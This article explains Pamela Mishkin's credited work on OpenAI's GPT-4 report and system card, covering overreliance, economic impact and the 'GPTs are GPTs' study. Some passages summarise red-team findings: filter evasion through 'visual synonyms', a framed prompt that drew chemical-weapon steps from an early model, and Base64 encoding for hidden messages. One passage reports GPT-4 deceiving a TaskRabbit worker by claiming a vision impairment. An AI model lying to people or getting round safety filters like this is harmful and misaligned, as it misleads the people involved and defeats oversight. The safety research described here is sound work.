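# Pamela Mishkin's role in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and system card

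## What the GPT-4 report and system card are, and how OpenAI came to write them

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 14 March 2023. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. By doing this repeatedly, it can answer questions, write code or summarise documents. GPT-4 takes in text and images and produces text. OpenAI published two documents with it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's abilities, limits and test results, and ends with a long list of credits. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers the risks OpenAI looked for, how it tested for them, and what it did about the problems it found. The credits list Pamela Mishkin, who worked at OpenAI, as lead for the evaluations of economic impact and overreliance. Overreliance means trusting a model so much that its mistakes go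 unnoticed or oversight lapses.

The technical report is mostly about performance. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI's engineers predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance by extrapolating from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. The company left out the model's size, its hardware and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety.

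The system card covers more than the model, because OpenAI counted usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. Its twelve risk headings include hallucinations (confidently made-up facts), harmful content, weapons, cybersecurity, economic impacts and overreliance. It does not cover image input or custom versions of the model. OpenAI chose the printed examples by hand to illustrate problems, so they don't show how often the model fails.

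Much of the card compares two versions of the model: GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had minimal safety training, and GPT-4-launch, which was close to the version the public received. OpenAI got from the first to the second mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people first write example answers, which GPT-4 learns to imitate. People then rank several of its outputs from best to worst, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Finally, GPT-4 generates more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

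### Mishkin's background

In an undated online biography, Mishkin lists a degree in computer science and mathematics from Williams College, a master's in technology policy from Cambridge, research on economic policy at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and work with a British government department on online advertising. Mishkin then led product management at The Whistle, a small start-up that built software for human rights groups, before joining the OpenAI Scholars programme in early 2020. The programme was for people from groups under-represented in deep learning, and Mishkin was due to stay for four months.

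In *Getting Started @OpenAI*, a blog post from February 2020, Mishkin professed to know almost nothing about deep learning for language and set out to learn how people define and build safe language models. Mishkin had seen companies where policy staff and engineers treated each other as opponents, with regulation seen as an obstacle to interesting work. Mishkin argued instead that "policy introduces interesting constraints to engineering problems". On that view, standards, norms and models can develop together, each shaping the others. This first post by a newcomer shows an interest in joining policy to technical work before Mishkin had a part in any of the company's releases, but it isn't evidence of who argued for what inside OpenAI three years later.

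Mishkin was the sixth-listed author of the 2022 InstructGPT paper, in which OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to follow instructions. OpenAI cites that paper as part of the basis for GPT-4's training.

### The earlier release documents

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI had been publishing on the risks of its models for four years. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, so it could watch for misuse before releasing the largest one. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 included a section on broader impacts that covered misuse, bias and energy use. Mishkin is not an author of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 papers, and the GPT-2 release was over before the scholars programme began.

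OpenAI gave GPT-3 to vetted developers and companies for commercial use while outside scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, conceded to a reporter in 2021 that this approach might have to change for future models, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).

Codex, a model that writes computer code, came out in 2021. The impact section of its paper went further than GPT-3's and covered over-reliance and effects on the labour market. Mishkin is one of the paper's 58 authors, but that credit reveals little about Mishkin's individual work. Mishkin's link to the method behind the section is clearer. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in full and lists Heidy Khlaaf and Mishkin as its two primary authors.

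In hazard analysis, a technique from safety-critical engineering, an engineer lists what could go wrong, rates how bad and how likely each event is, and decides what to control first. Khlaaf and colleagues thought nobody knew the failure modes of language models well enough to begin such an analysis, so they first tested Codex's abilities. Codex handled relationships among two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more, and it could not produce correct code for processes that run at the same time.

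Those results informed the ratings. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor), and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In a sample table, help with building weapons or aerospace systems gets 1E, because Codex was not capable of it. Code with built-in bias, such as a program that assumes everyone is male or female, gets 2B. Under the framework, that grade means operations should stop until someone fixes the problem. Usage policies, blocked outputs and better documentation lower the rating to 2C, where senior management decides whether to accept the risk. Khlaaf and colleagues lacked hard data for many of the probabilities, so they used qualitative grades instead.

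Two of the listed hazards relate to Mishkin's later credits. One is over-trust, which the team casually called "falling asleep at the wheel": developers rely on generated code and miss safety problems they would have caught by hand. The other is economic harm, since code-writing tools could displace some jobs, concentrate power, and leave out people without the hardware or skills to use them. Both subjects reappeared as headings in the GPT-4 system card. Five people wrote the paper, so we can't tell from it who drafted which hazard, but it does show that Mishkin was at the forefront of work on both topics before GPT-4.

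The direct forerunner of the GPT-4 card is "DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations", which OpenAI published in 2022 with DALL·E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. According to its opening lines, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it summarizes initial findings on risks and the measures against them. In OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the link to it already has the file name "system-card". The evidence for its authorship is a citation in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which credits Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, in that order. Mishkin and Ahmad also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so this is OpenAI staff describing their own work, though they were well placed to get the names right.

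For the DALL·E 2 document, OpenAI added outside testing before release. In February 2022 it invited 23 external researchers to "red team" the system, or look for flaws as an adversary would. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. Vox reported that OpenAI did so, giving about 400 people access at first. In May 2022 Jang, writing for OpenAI, announced a plan to admit up to 1,000 more each week. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the testers also found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of something that merely looks like forbidden content, got past the filters against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before deployment.

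Some problems could not be fixed without side effects. When OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data to protect women from harm, DALL·E 2 produced fewer pictures of women overall. OpenAI also acknowledged in the document that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. It returned to this concern about competition with GPT-4, under the heading "acceleration".

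### Testing GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, education, law, economics and healthcare. The technical report thanks 41 of them by name and notes that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans. Lama Ahmad is credited with leading the programme.

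OpenAI's staff generally choose the initial topics for such an exercise because they see the early results before anyone else. Ahmad and colleagues write that the priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. They do not name economics as a priority, though OpenAI also recruited people from that field.

OpenAI worked in rounds, starting with a guess about where the worst risks lay, then having the experts probe the model, adding safeguards and testing again. The experts used GPT-4-early and then precursors of GPT-4-launch with unfinished safeguards. They had found the raw model, before any fine-tuning, too hard to use for finding problems, so OpenAI did not build the card around it.

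A month after the model's release, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of the interviewees earned about $100 an hour. If that range held for all 50 testers, the whole outside effort came to between 500 and 2,000 hours, which is a small amount of time for a dozen categories of risk.

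Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. With plug-ins that gave the model access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. The system card describes a similar but less dangerous case. An unnamed tester linked GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a tool that checks whether a chemical is for sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the combined system found alternative compounds that anyone with the right address could buy. OpenAI acknowledged that the same steps would work if the starting compound were dangerous.

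OpenAI used findings like these in training. It collected extra data to teach the model to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals, and printed one expert's prompt to show the effect. The prompt is worded as if it introduces an existing text that explains, in simple language, how to make such a chemical at home. The early model gave the steps, but the version labelled "March 14 GPT-4" declined.

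OpenAI also used the testers' prompts in a further stage of training, which it added because after RLHF alone the model still sometimes answered harmful requests and sometimes refused harmless ones. In this stage, a copy of GPT-4 graded each answer against a human-written rubric that distinguished proper refusals, evasive refusals, forbidden content and safe replies. The grade became part of the reward. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but determined users could still get around the safeguards.

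Red teamers also noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this led OpenAI to build tests of whether one model could encode a message for another to read.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested for a more speculative danger, that GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and computing power without human help. It concluded from preliminary experiments that the model could not. In one task, though, GPT-4 persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. The Center had access only to early versions, which it could not fine-tune, so its conclusion does not cover the released model. OpenAI says the released model improved in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones.

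OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It says it carried out internal adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch on 10 March, having already tested several similar versions. It also says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the release. During that time it asked expert forecasters how the manner of release might affect the race among AI developers, and they predicted that delaying a further six months would slow it.

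### Who the testers were, and what the method can show

OpenAI says in the card that it picked experts for their research or experience in the risk areas. The resulting group had a great deal of higher education or industry experience, and mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how the experts interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought that its way of finding experts favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

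Murgia's interviews with testers illustrate that bias. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested it in both English and Farsi. She found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi, and that even later versions produced open stereotypes about marginalised groups. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of view. With so few testers working in other languages, OpenAI could easily have missed problems like those Pakzad found.

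Other testers were more satisfied. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI had done well at removing overt toxicity. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher, was initially surprised by how much detail the model gave when helping with a cyberattack on military systems, but found its responses considerably safer over the months. Kahn's account, from outside the company, supports the card's description of successively safer versions.

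OpenAI explained the method most fully in the November 2024 paper by Ahmad and colleagues. Mishkin is the last of its four authors, all of whom had led or co-led part of the GPT-4 evaluations or the card. Oddly, the acknowledgements also thank Mishkin for advice and comments, as they would an outside reader, so the byline is weak evidence that Mishkin designed the method.

The paper is most useful on a trade-off that GPT-4's testers had faced. Testing an early model without safeguards shows the underlying risk while there is still time to act, but the model is awkward to use and does not behave like the finished product. Testing a deployed system shows exactly what users face, but only after they have been exposed to it. Ahmad and colleagues add that findings go stale as models change, that the work can distress the people who do it, and that early access can give testers an unfair advantage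 in their own research or business. Judging how dangerous an answer is also takes more knowledge as models become more capable. For these reasons they call for combining red teaming with "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. With GPT-4, OpenAI had picked the testers, decided which versions they saw, and judged for itself when the model was ready.

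## What the credits say Mishkin did, and what the card says about overreliance

The system card doesn't list the staff who worked on it, so the evidence for Mishkin's role comes mainly from the credits at the end of the technical report. OpenAI asks readers to cite that report as "OpenAI (2023)", with no individual author, and gives a shared mailbox for correspondence. The credits divide the project into areas such as pretraining, vision, evaluation and deployment. For each area, they first list the core contributors with their individual responsibilities, such as "Reward model lead", and then list the teams for particular tasks by name only.

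OpenAI sorted the lists alphabetically, so readers can't tell from a person's place in one how much they did. The credits aren't ordered by seniority either, since Sam Altman, the chief executive, appears near the end under "Additional contributions".

Mishkin is one of 14 core contributors in evaluation and analysis, with the title "Economic impact & overreliance evaluations lead". Eight of the 14 share a responsibility with one co-lead, but Mishkin is the sole lead for economic impact and for overreliance.

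Mishkin's name is also on eight team lists. OpenAI does not describe the tasks in the credits, but most of them are fairly clear from the headings and the rest of the report.

| Team list | People | The work |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset contributions | 39 | Producing or preparing data for the later stages of training, after the model had learned to predict text |
| Refusals | 14 | Training the model to decline harmful requests without declining harmless ones |
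| Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work | 14 | Earlier research on learning from human feedback, on which GPT-4's training built |
| OpenAI Evals library | 10 | Building software, which OpenAI released publicly, for creating and running tests of language models |
| Economic impact evaluation | 4 | Assessing how GPT-4 might affect jobs and the economy |
| Overreliance analysis | 3 | Studying how users might come to trust the model too much |
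| OpenAI adversarial testers | 62 | Trying to make the model misbehave, as the outside experts also did |
| System card & broader impacts analysis | 42 | Analysing the model's effects on society and preparing the system card |

The two smallest lists are the best evidence that Mishkin did substantial work. One of 62 testers may have spent only a few hours on the work, but the lead of a team of three or four very probably did much of it. Mishkin worked with Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Aalok Mehta on economic impact, and with Miles Brundage and Michael Lampe on overreliance. Eloundou also co-led the safety evaluations, Lampe led the privacy evaluations, and Mehta worked on communications. OpenAI also thanks Manning among the expert testers, so the economics team seems to have included someone from outside the company.

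The lists also show that Mishkin worked on more than policy for GPT-4. Datasets and refusals come under reinforcement learning and alignment, the area that turned the raw model into one that follows instructions. The InstructGPT credit is for older research, so it is not evidence of work on GPT-4.

### What the credits leave open

Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger co-led the system card. Mishkin is on a list that covers both the card and the analysis behind it, so someone listed there could have supplied findings without writing any of the card.

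Mishkin is not among the 29 people whom OpenAI credits with "Blog post & paper content", a list that includes both co-leads of the card, Brundage, and Eloundou. The "paper" is presumably the technical report, since the card has its own list. If so, Mishkin probably had little to do with writing the announcement or the main report, but the omission doesn't show who wrote the card's sections on economics and overreliance. Mishkin may have, since the lead on a subject would naturally draft the section about it, but the credits don't confirm this.

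Comparing writing styles wouldn't settle the matter either. OpenAI used GPT-4 to help with wording throughout the technical report, and to summarise text and copy-edit the card. The company also revised the card after the release. The copy on its website describes a flaw involving DALL·E 3, a later image model. Several people and a language model may have worked on a single sentence in that copy.

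The lists also contain small mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo and Shyamal Anadkat each appear twice among the adversarial testers, and one tester appears only as "Janko". OpenAI lists David Farhi as the person who handled authorship and credit, but does not define "lead" or explain how much work someone had to do to be listed.

OpenAI cites 105 works in the card, and Mishkin is an author of four of them: the Codex and InstructGPT papers, a 2022 post on lessons from the misuse of language models, and the hazard analysis for Codex. OpenAI cites the hazard analysis where it explains how it chose the risk areas for expert testing. This links Mishkin's earlier work to the card's method, but it doesn't show that Mishkin made the link. The hazard analysis's other authors include Krueger, who co-led the card, and Khlaaf, who commented on drafts of it.

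OpenAI kept crediting people by task when it brought image input to ChatGPT later in 2023. Its separate web page of credits, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), again has named leads, alphabetical lists and the citation "OpenAI (2023)". The page lists Brundage and Lampe under policy research but does not list Mishkin. It has no heading for economic impact or overreliance, so Mishkin's absence may just reflect a narrower project. It also has no heading for work on the system card, so it is less informative than the GPT-4 credits.

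### How overreliance arises

The card's chapter on risks ends with about a page on overreliance. GPT-4 still makes up facts and sticks to wrong answers, often more convincingly than earlier models did. Its tone can be authoritative, and a false detail may appear among many accurate ones.

OpenAI describes three ways users can rely on the model too much. They may stop looking for errors because they trust it, a hazard Khlaaf and colleagues had already listed for Codex. They may supervise it less closely than the task requires. Or they may use it in a field they don't know, where even careful reading is unlikely to expose a mistake. Over time, people who depend on the model may lose important skills or fail to develop new ones.

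OpenAI also describes a related danger in the card that could arise even if each user were reasonably careful. If several banks consulted GPT-4 about risks in the economy, its advice could push them towards similar decisions, which might create a new risk to the whole financial system. Checking each answer for factual errors would not reveal this risk, because it comes from many institutions acting on similar advice.

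OpenAI expects overreliance to grow as models improve and spread, because mistakes become harder for an ordinary user to detect and each correct answer gives the user more reason to trust the next one. In the card's section on hallucinations, OpenAI likewise argues that they can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people who find it reliable on familiar subjects then trust it on unfamiliar ones.

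A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and users catch 60% of the mistakes, so 80 get through. If a better model makes 100 mistakes, but its users have relaxed and catch 10% of them, 90 get through.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented additions when told to use only a given text. It gave no figures for how often users caught the remaining mistakes, so the card does not establish whether overreliance was growing.

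The card's overreliance section cites only one source, a June 2022 literature review by Passi and Vorvoreanu, to support the point that people challenge a model less as they come to trust it. The review predates ChatGPT, so it could not draw on research into how the public used ChatGPT or GPT-4.

### What OpenAI did about it, and what it asked of others

OpenAI leaves much of the remedy to the developers who build products on its models. OpenAI recommends that they:

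- give users detailed documentation of what the system can and can't do, and guidance on getting good results from it;
- avoid misleading claims about the model, including any suggestion that it is human;
- consider how changes to its style, tone or apparent personality might affect people;
- tell users that they need to evaluate its answers critically.

This is sensible advice, but OpenAI does not say in the section whether it checks that developers follow it. OpenAI could also apply much of the advice directly, since it ran ChatGPT itself.

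OpenAI made GPT-4 stricter about requests that break its rules and more willing to answer those it could safely fulfil, partly so that users would take refusals seriously. In an example from the technical report, the early model declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, as if the question were about something illegal. The later model warned that smoking is harmful and then suggested places to buy them.

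If a model refuses harmless questions, people learn to ignore its refusals, so this change probably helped with that part of the problem. It does much less for someone who believes an invented fact, because the model has not refused anything. Mishkin led on overreliance and is also on the refusals list, so may have contributed to the change through both roles, but 14 people share the refusals credit.

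### Whether cautious wording helps

Hedging means wording an answer cautiously, for example by admitting doubt or adding a warning. OpenAI names hedging and documentation among its existing defences against overreliance, but later in the same section it warns that hedging may make overreliance worse.

The system card gives two reasons why the model's caution may lead to overreliance. Users may take caution as a sign that the model knows its limits, and so trust it more, although it doesn't always admit them. They may also stop noticing the warnings after seeing many of them.

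One of the card's appendices suggests another reason why hedges might be a poor guide. OpenAI wrote several rubrics to steer the model's behaviour, and the appendix contains one for grading answers to medical, legal and similar questions. Whether its advice is right or wrong, a successful answer must disclaim expertise, use conditional phrases such as "you could", and encourage the user to consult a professional. There are good reasons to send people to a doctor or a lawyer, but a warning on every answer about a topic can't help a user tell which answers contain mistakes.

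In the technical report, OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were correct. Before the later stages of training, the two matched closely, so answers given a probability of about 80% were right about 80% of the time. Afterwards the match was significantly worse. The test used the model's internal probabilities rather than words such as "perhaps", so it did not measure hedging directly. But when those probabilities are a weaker guide to accuracy, they are also less useful for determining where the model should express doubt.

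OpenAI cites "some of our early studies" as evidence that hedging can backfire, but gives no design, sample size, results or publication for them. It gives more detail about a comparison between GPT-4-launch and GPT-3.5. It collected 5,214 user prompts and showed people the two models' answers in random order, without revealing which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-4-launch on 70.2% of the prompts. Without such details for the hedging studies, the claim is only a plausible hypothesis. OpenAI itself says only that the studies "suggest" hedging "may" have this effect.

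A good test would give two similar groups of users the same answers, some right and some wrong, but hedge the answers for only one group. The researchers would then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. They would need to count the right ones because a warning that made people reject everything would reduce overreliance only by making the model useless. To find out whether hedging in one answer makes people trust the next one too much, they would also have to include some unhedged mistakes after the hedged answers. Testing whether people come to ignore warnings would take repeated sessions.

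The lack of detail also makes it hard to judge what Mishkin's title involved. The automated safety tests in the card cover forbidden content, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm, and OpenAI reports no score for overreliance. Mishkin's title refers to overreliance "evaluations", while the three-person team is listed under "Overreliance analysis". That team may well have run the early studies on hedging, but OpenAI does not say who did.

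## The card's discussion of economic effects and the study of exposed jobs

Mishkin's title also covers evaluations of economic impact, a subject that takes up about a page of the card. Unlike the section on hallucinations, which has test scores, the economics section has no measurements of GPT-4's effects. OpenAI instead cites research on earlier models, describes effects it thinks are possible, and promises to study them.

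Most of the research the card cites on economic effects is about augmentation, or AI helping people do their jobs. OpenAI mentions studies of call centres, writing and coding, and notes that such help may improve job satisfaction and match candidates to more suitable jobs. But even workers who benefit have to learn new skills and routines. GPT-4 or a later model might also automate some jobs entirely and put people out of work. OpenAI expects the effects to reach jobs that take years of education and experience, such as those in legal services.

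OpenAI also expects the gains and losses to be uneven. Automation has tended to increase inequality, and GPT-4 could do the same by displacing workers, pushing down wages where it is a cheap alternative to human labor, or mainly helping people with good access to the new tools. Control over training data could also shift power between firms.

GPT-4 might also entrench established businesses, because its knowledge stops at a cutoff date and ChatGPT shows only one answer to each question. OpenAI's example is a request for the best bagel place in New York. At a "temperature" of zero, the least random setting, the model always gives the same answer. If thousands of people ask, they are all sent to the same shop, which can't be one that opened after the cutoff. OpenAI doesn't estimate how large this effect might be.

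The section ends with plans for surveys of users and firms, a programme giving researchers access to the models, and experiments on how access to them changes workers' performance on more complex tasks. OpenAI also advises readers not to focus too much on what models can do now, because it expects software built on GPT-4 to solve harder problems than the model can alone. That idea became central to a study Mishkin co-wrote.

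### "GPTs are GPTs"

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of the work in American jobs could be done faster with language models. It appeared on 17 March 2023, three days after the release of GPT-4, and the journal *Science* published a version in 2024. The title is a pun meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the family of models to which GPT-4 belongs, are general-purpose technologies. Economists use that term for inventions, such as the steam engine, that spread through the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

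The four authors are Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Mishkin, and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. Eloundou, Manning, and Mishkin were also on GPT-4's four-person economic impact team, and the paper's acknowledgements thank the fourth member, Aalok Mehta, for feedback. Mishkin is the corresponding author but not the lead author, since all four contributed equally and are listed alphabetically.

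In the technical report, OpenAI promised that it would soon publish "initial ideas for projecting AI's possible economic impacts". Judging by its timing, subject and shared staff, the study probably fulfils at least part of that promise, but OpenAI did not name the planned publication and does not cite the study in the card.

### How the study measures exposure

Eloundou and colleagues used O*NET, an American database that describes 1,016 occupations. It contains 19,265 tasks, each tied to an occupation, and 2,087 broader work activities that several occupations may share. Raters gave each item one of three main labels:

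- **E0 (no exposure):** the model would not halve the time needed, or would lower the quality of the work.
- **E1 (direct exposure):** a worker with ChatGPT or a similar tool could do the work in half the time or less, at equal quality.
- **E2 (exposure through software):** the model alone could not save that much time, but additional software built on it could.

Repairing factory equipment is E0 because it requires manual work. Prescribing an antihistamine is E2 because a system could suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription, but a person would still have to decide. Raters had to imagine software that often did not exist yet to assign E2.

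People rated every work activity and some of the tasks. The authors rated the activities that clearly required physical work, and paid annotators did most of the rest. Separately, an early version of GPT-4 rated every task, using slightly different instructions.

The study then combines the labels into three measures. Alpha is the share of an occupation's tasks labelled E1. Beta is alpha plus half the share labelled E2, to reflect the extra investment that new software requires. Zeta is alpha plus the full share labelled E2. Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its alpha is 0.2, its beta is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its zeta is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

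| Measure | Formula | Average occupation, rated by people | Average occupation, rated by GPT-4 | Workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 19% |
| Zeta | E1 + E2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 49% |

The study's two best-known findings use beta. About 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. As the last column shows, the second figure depends heavily on the measure. By the human ratings, it is 3% for the model alone and 49% with all the software that raters could imagine.

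Beta isn't a share of tasks, either. In the example, software could speed up six of the ten tasks, yet beta is 0.4. A job with only E2 tasks would score 0.5. The half weight is a reasonable compromise, but it was chosen rather than estimated from data on how firms adopt software.

The results support the expectation in the card that highly educated workers would be affected. Average beta in the human ratings is 0.47 for occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree and 0.20 for those that require a high school diploma. Higher-paid jobs are generally more exposed, with many exceptions. Jobs that depend on writing or programming score high, while 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, have no exposed tasks.

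### How reliable the ratings are

For alpha, the human and GPT-4 ratings agree 80.8% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 75% agreement because each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed. Two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would both pick a given task 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both leave it out 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. The actual agreement is only a little higher than 75%, which fits the ratings' low correlation of 0.22 (1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relationship).

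The results for zeta are much better. People marked 47% of tasks as exposed and GPT-4 marked 56%, so they would agree on about 50% by chance. They agreed on 82.1%, with a correlation of 0.654. It seems to have been easier to judge whether a language model could ever help with a task than whether ChatGPT alone was enough.

The human and GPT-4 ratings also rank individual occupations differently. On alpha, interpreters and translators rank first in the human ratings, at 76.5%, while mathematicians rank first in GPT-4's, at 100%. On zeta, people rated 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 rated 86. The 3% figure and any ranking based on alpha are therefore less dependable than the broad finding that exposure is widespread.

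Even good agreement between the human and GPT-4 ratings wouldn't prove that the ratings are right. The two sets were not fully independent, because the team adjusted GPT-4's instructions to make its ratings match the authors' labels more closely. The team also didn't time workers doing the tasks with and without a model.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge many of the study's weaknesses. The paid annotators had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI's alignment work, so they knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. They mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. One activity, carrying out financial transactions, covers both a casino worker who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations. Some results look odd, such as the fairly high exposure of barbers, which arises partly because the main analysis ignores how important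 each task is to a job.

The authors also acknowledge that a job may be more than a list of tasks and that, if so, their analysis would largely be invalid. They studied only the United States and did not predict when firms would adopt the technology.

Exposure does not distinguish between a tool that helps a worker and one that replaces the worker, so it is not a forecast of job loss. Benzell and Fradkin, who host an economics podcast, also emphasised the difference between exposure and automation when they interviewed Rock.

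The study's example of legal work connects Mishkin's two subjects. How useful a model is to lawyers depends partly on whether they can trust its answers without checking the original documents. Lawyers save less time if they check everything, but they risk the overreliance described in the card if they stop checking too soon.

### Mishkin's later work

*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (2025), by Benjamin Labaschin and the same four authors, applied the measure to companies. It combined the occupation scores with data on how many people each of 7,894 publicly traded American firms employed in each occupation. In the average firm, 17% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, 47% on beta and 77% on zeta. Companies with more technology workers and more staff with AI skills tended to score higher.

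These averages are well above those for occupations, probably because listed companies employ many office workers. Any errors in the original ratings also affect the averages, since the team did not reassess the tasks. The study shows where exposed jobs are concentrated, but not whether the companies used AI or changed their staffing.

Mishkin also co-wrote a 2025 paper on evaluating language models while people work with them. It comes closer to the experiments OpenAI promised in the card, although OpenAI hasn't linked the two. The researchers had 34 financial professionals value a company using GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The researchers split the job into smaller steps, tracked which step each part of the conversation was about, and had experts grade the results.

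People who used more of the model's material generally produced better work. Quality suffered most when the model moved the conversation on to a different step. Less experienced professionals gained more from the model's material but also lost more when the conversation became hard to follow. These are associations in a small group, so they don't prove that the model caused the differences. Still, the approach can show how a person and a model get through a long task together, which exposure scores can't.

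### Exposure compared with use and employment

By 2026 OpenAI had an economic research team that published separate reports on AI and jobs. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) starts from the 2023 exposure measure but argues that it is too blunt to show which jobs will change first. The report shows that the measure remained influential, but it is not evidence that Mishkin worked on the new framework, since the suggested citation lists Richmond as the only author.

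Richmond also considers whether a person must remain involved and whether lower prices would increase demand. Court reporters, for example, are among the most exposed workers by some measures, but in most jurisdictions the law requires a person to certify the transcript. If software becomes cheaper to write, customers may want so much more of it that firms keep hiring developers. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a post about the framework, makes the same argument.

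The framework sorts 921 occupations into four groups. Richmond compared each group's exposure with work-related use of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025 and with US unemployment from early 2024 to early 2026.

| Group | Share of jobs | Exposed work time | Work time matched by ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
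| May grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

The use data are not a strong independent test of the 2023 exposure ratings. Groups with more exposure also have more use, but Richmond counted use only on tasks that the ratings had marked as exposed, so a group with little exposure could not show high use. Dividing use by exposure gives between 22% and 31% for every group, which means that most of the difference in use comes from the ratings themselves.

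Richmond also didn't know what jobs the users had. The analysis matched conversations to O*NET tasks and counted each task towards the occupations that include it, though a request to summarise a document, for example, could come from almost anyone. *Work at the Frontier*, a later OpenAI report, instead compared messages with the occupations that ChatGPT Business customers had given. It also separated generic requests from those typical of the user's own occupation or of another one.

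Unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points in the least exposed group and by 0.3 points in each of the three more exposed groups, which is not the pattern that widespread displacement would produce. Richmond concludes that exposure is not yet strongly related to changes in employment.

This is useful evidence against large, general job losses by early 2026, but it could miss smaller or narrower ones. Richmond assigned unemployed people to their last occupation. People who had never had a job would have no last occupation, so a fall in hiring of new graduates might not appear. People who stopped looking for work would not count as unemployed. The comparison also doesn't separate AI from other causes, such as a downturn in construction, that could raise unemployment in the least exposed group.

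One weakness of the framework is that Richmond used GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, to judge where people remain necessary and how demand would respond to lower prices. The report describes the demand estimates as rough indicators. OpenAI still adapted the framework for Europe in *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, which again states that the categories are not forecasts. OpenAI's newsletter *AI at Work, Spring 2026* paired the framework with a survey of 5,060 people. Workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were no more worried about losing their jobs than most other workers, but they wanted more control over how their employers used AI.

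In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) describe the direct evidence on employment as mixed. They tested a different indicator, which compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills with growth in all hiring. Across 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in this indicator was associated with about 0.5 percentage points less employment growth.

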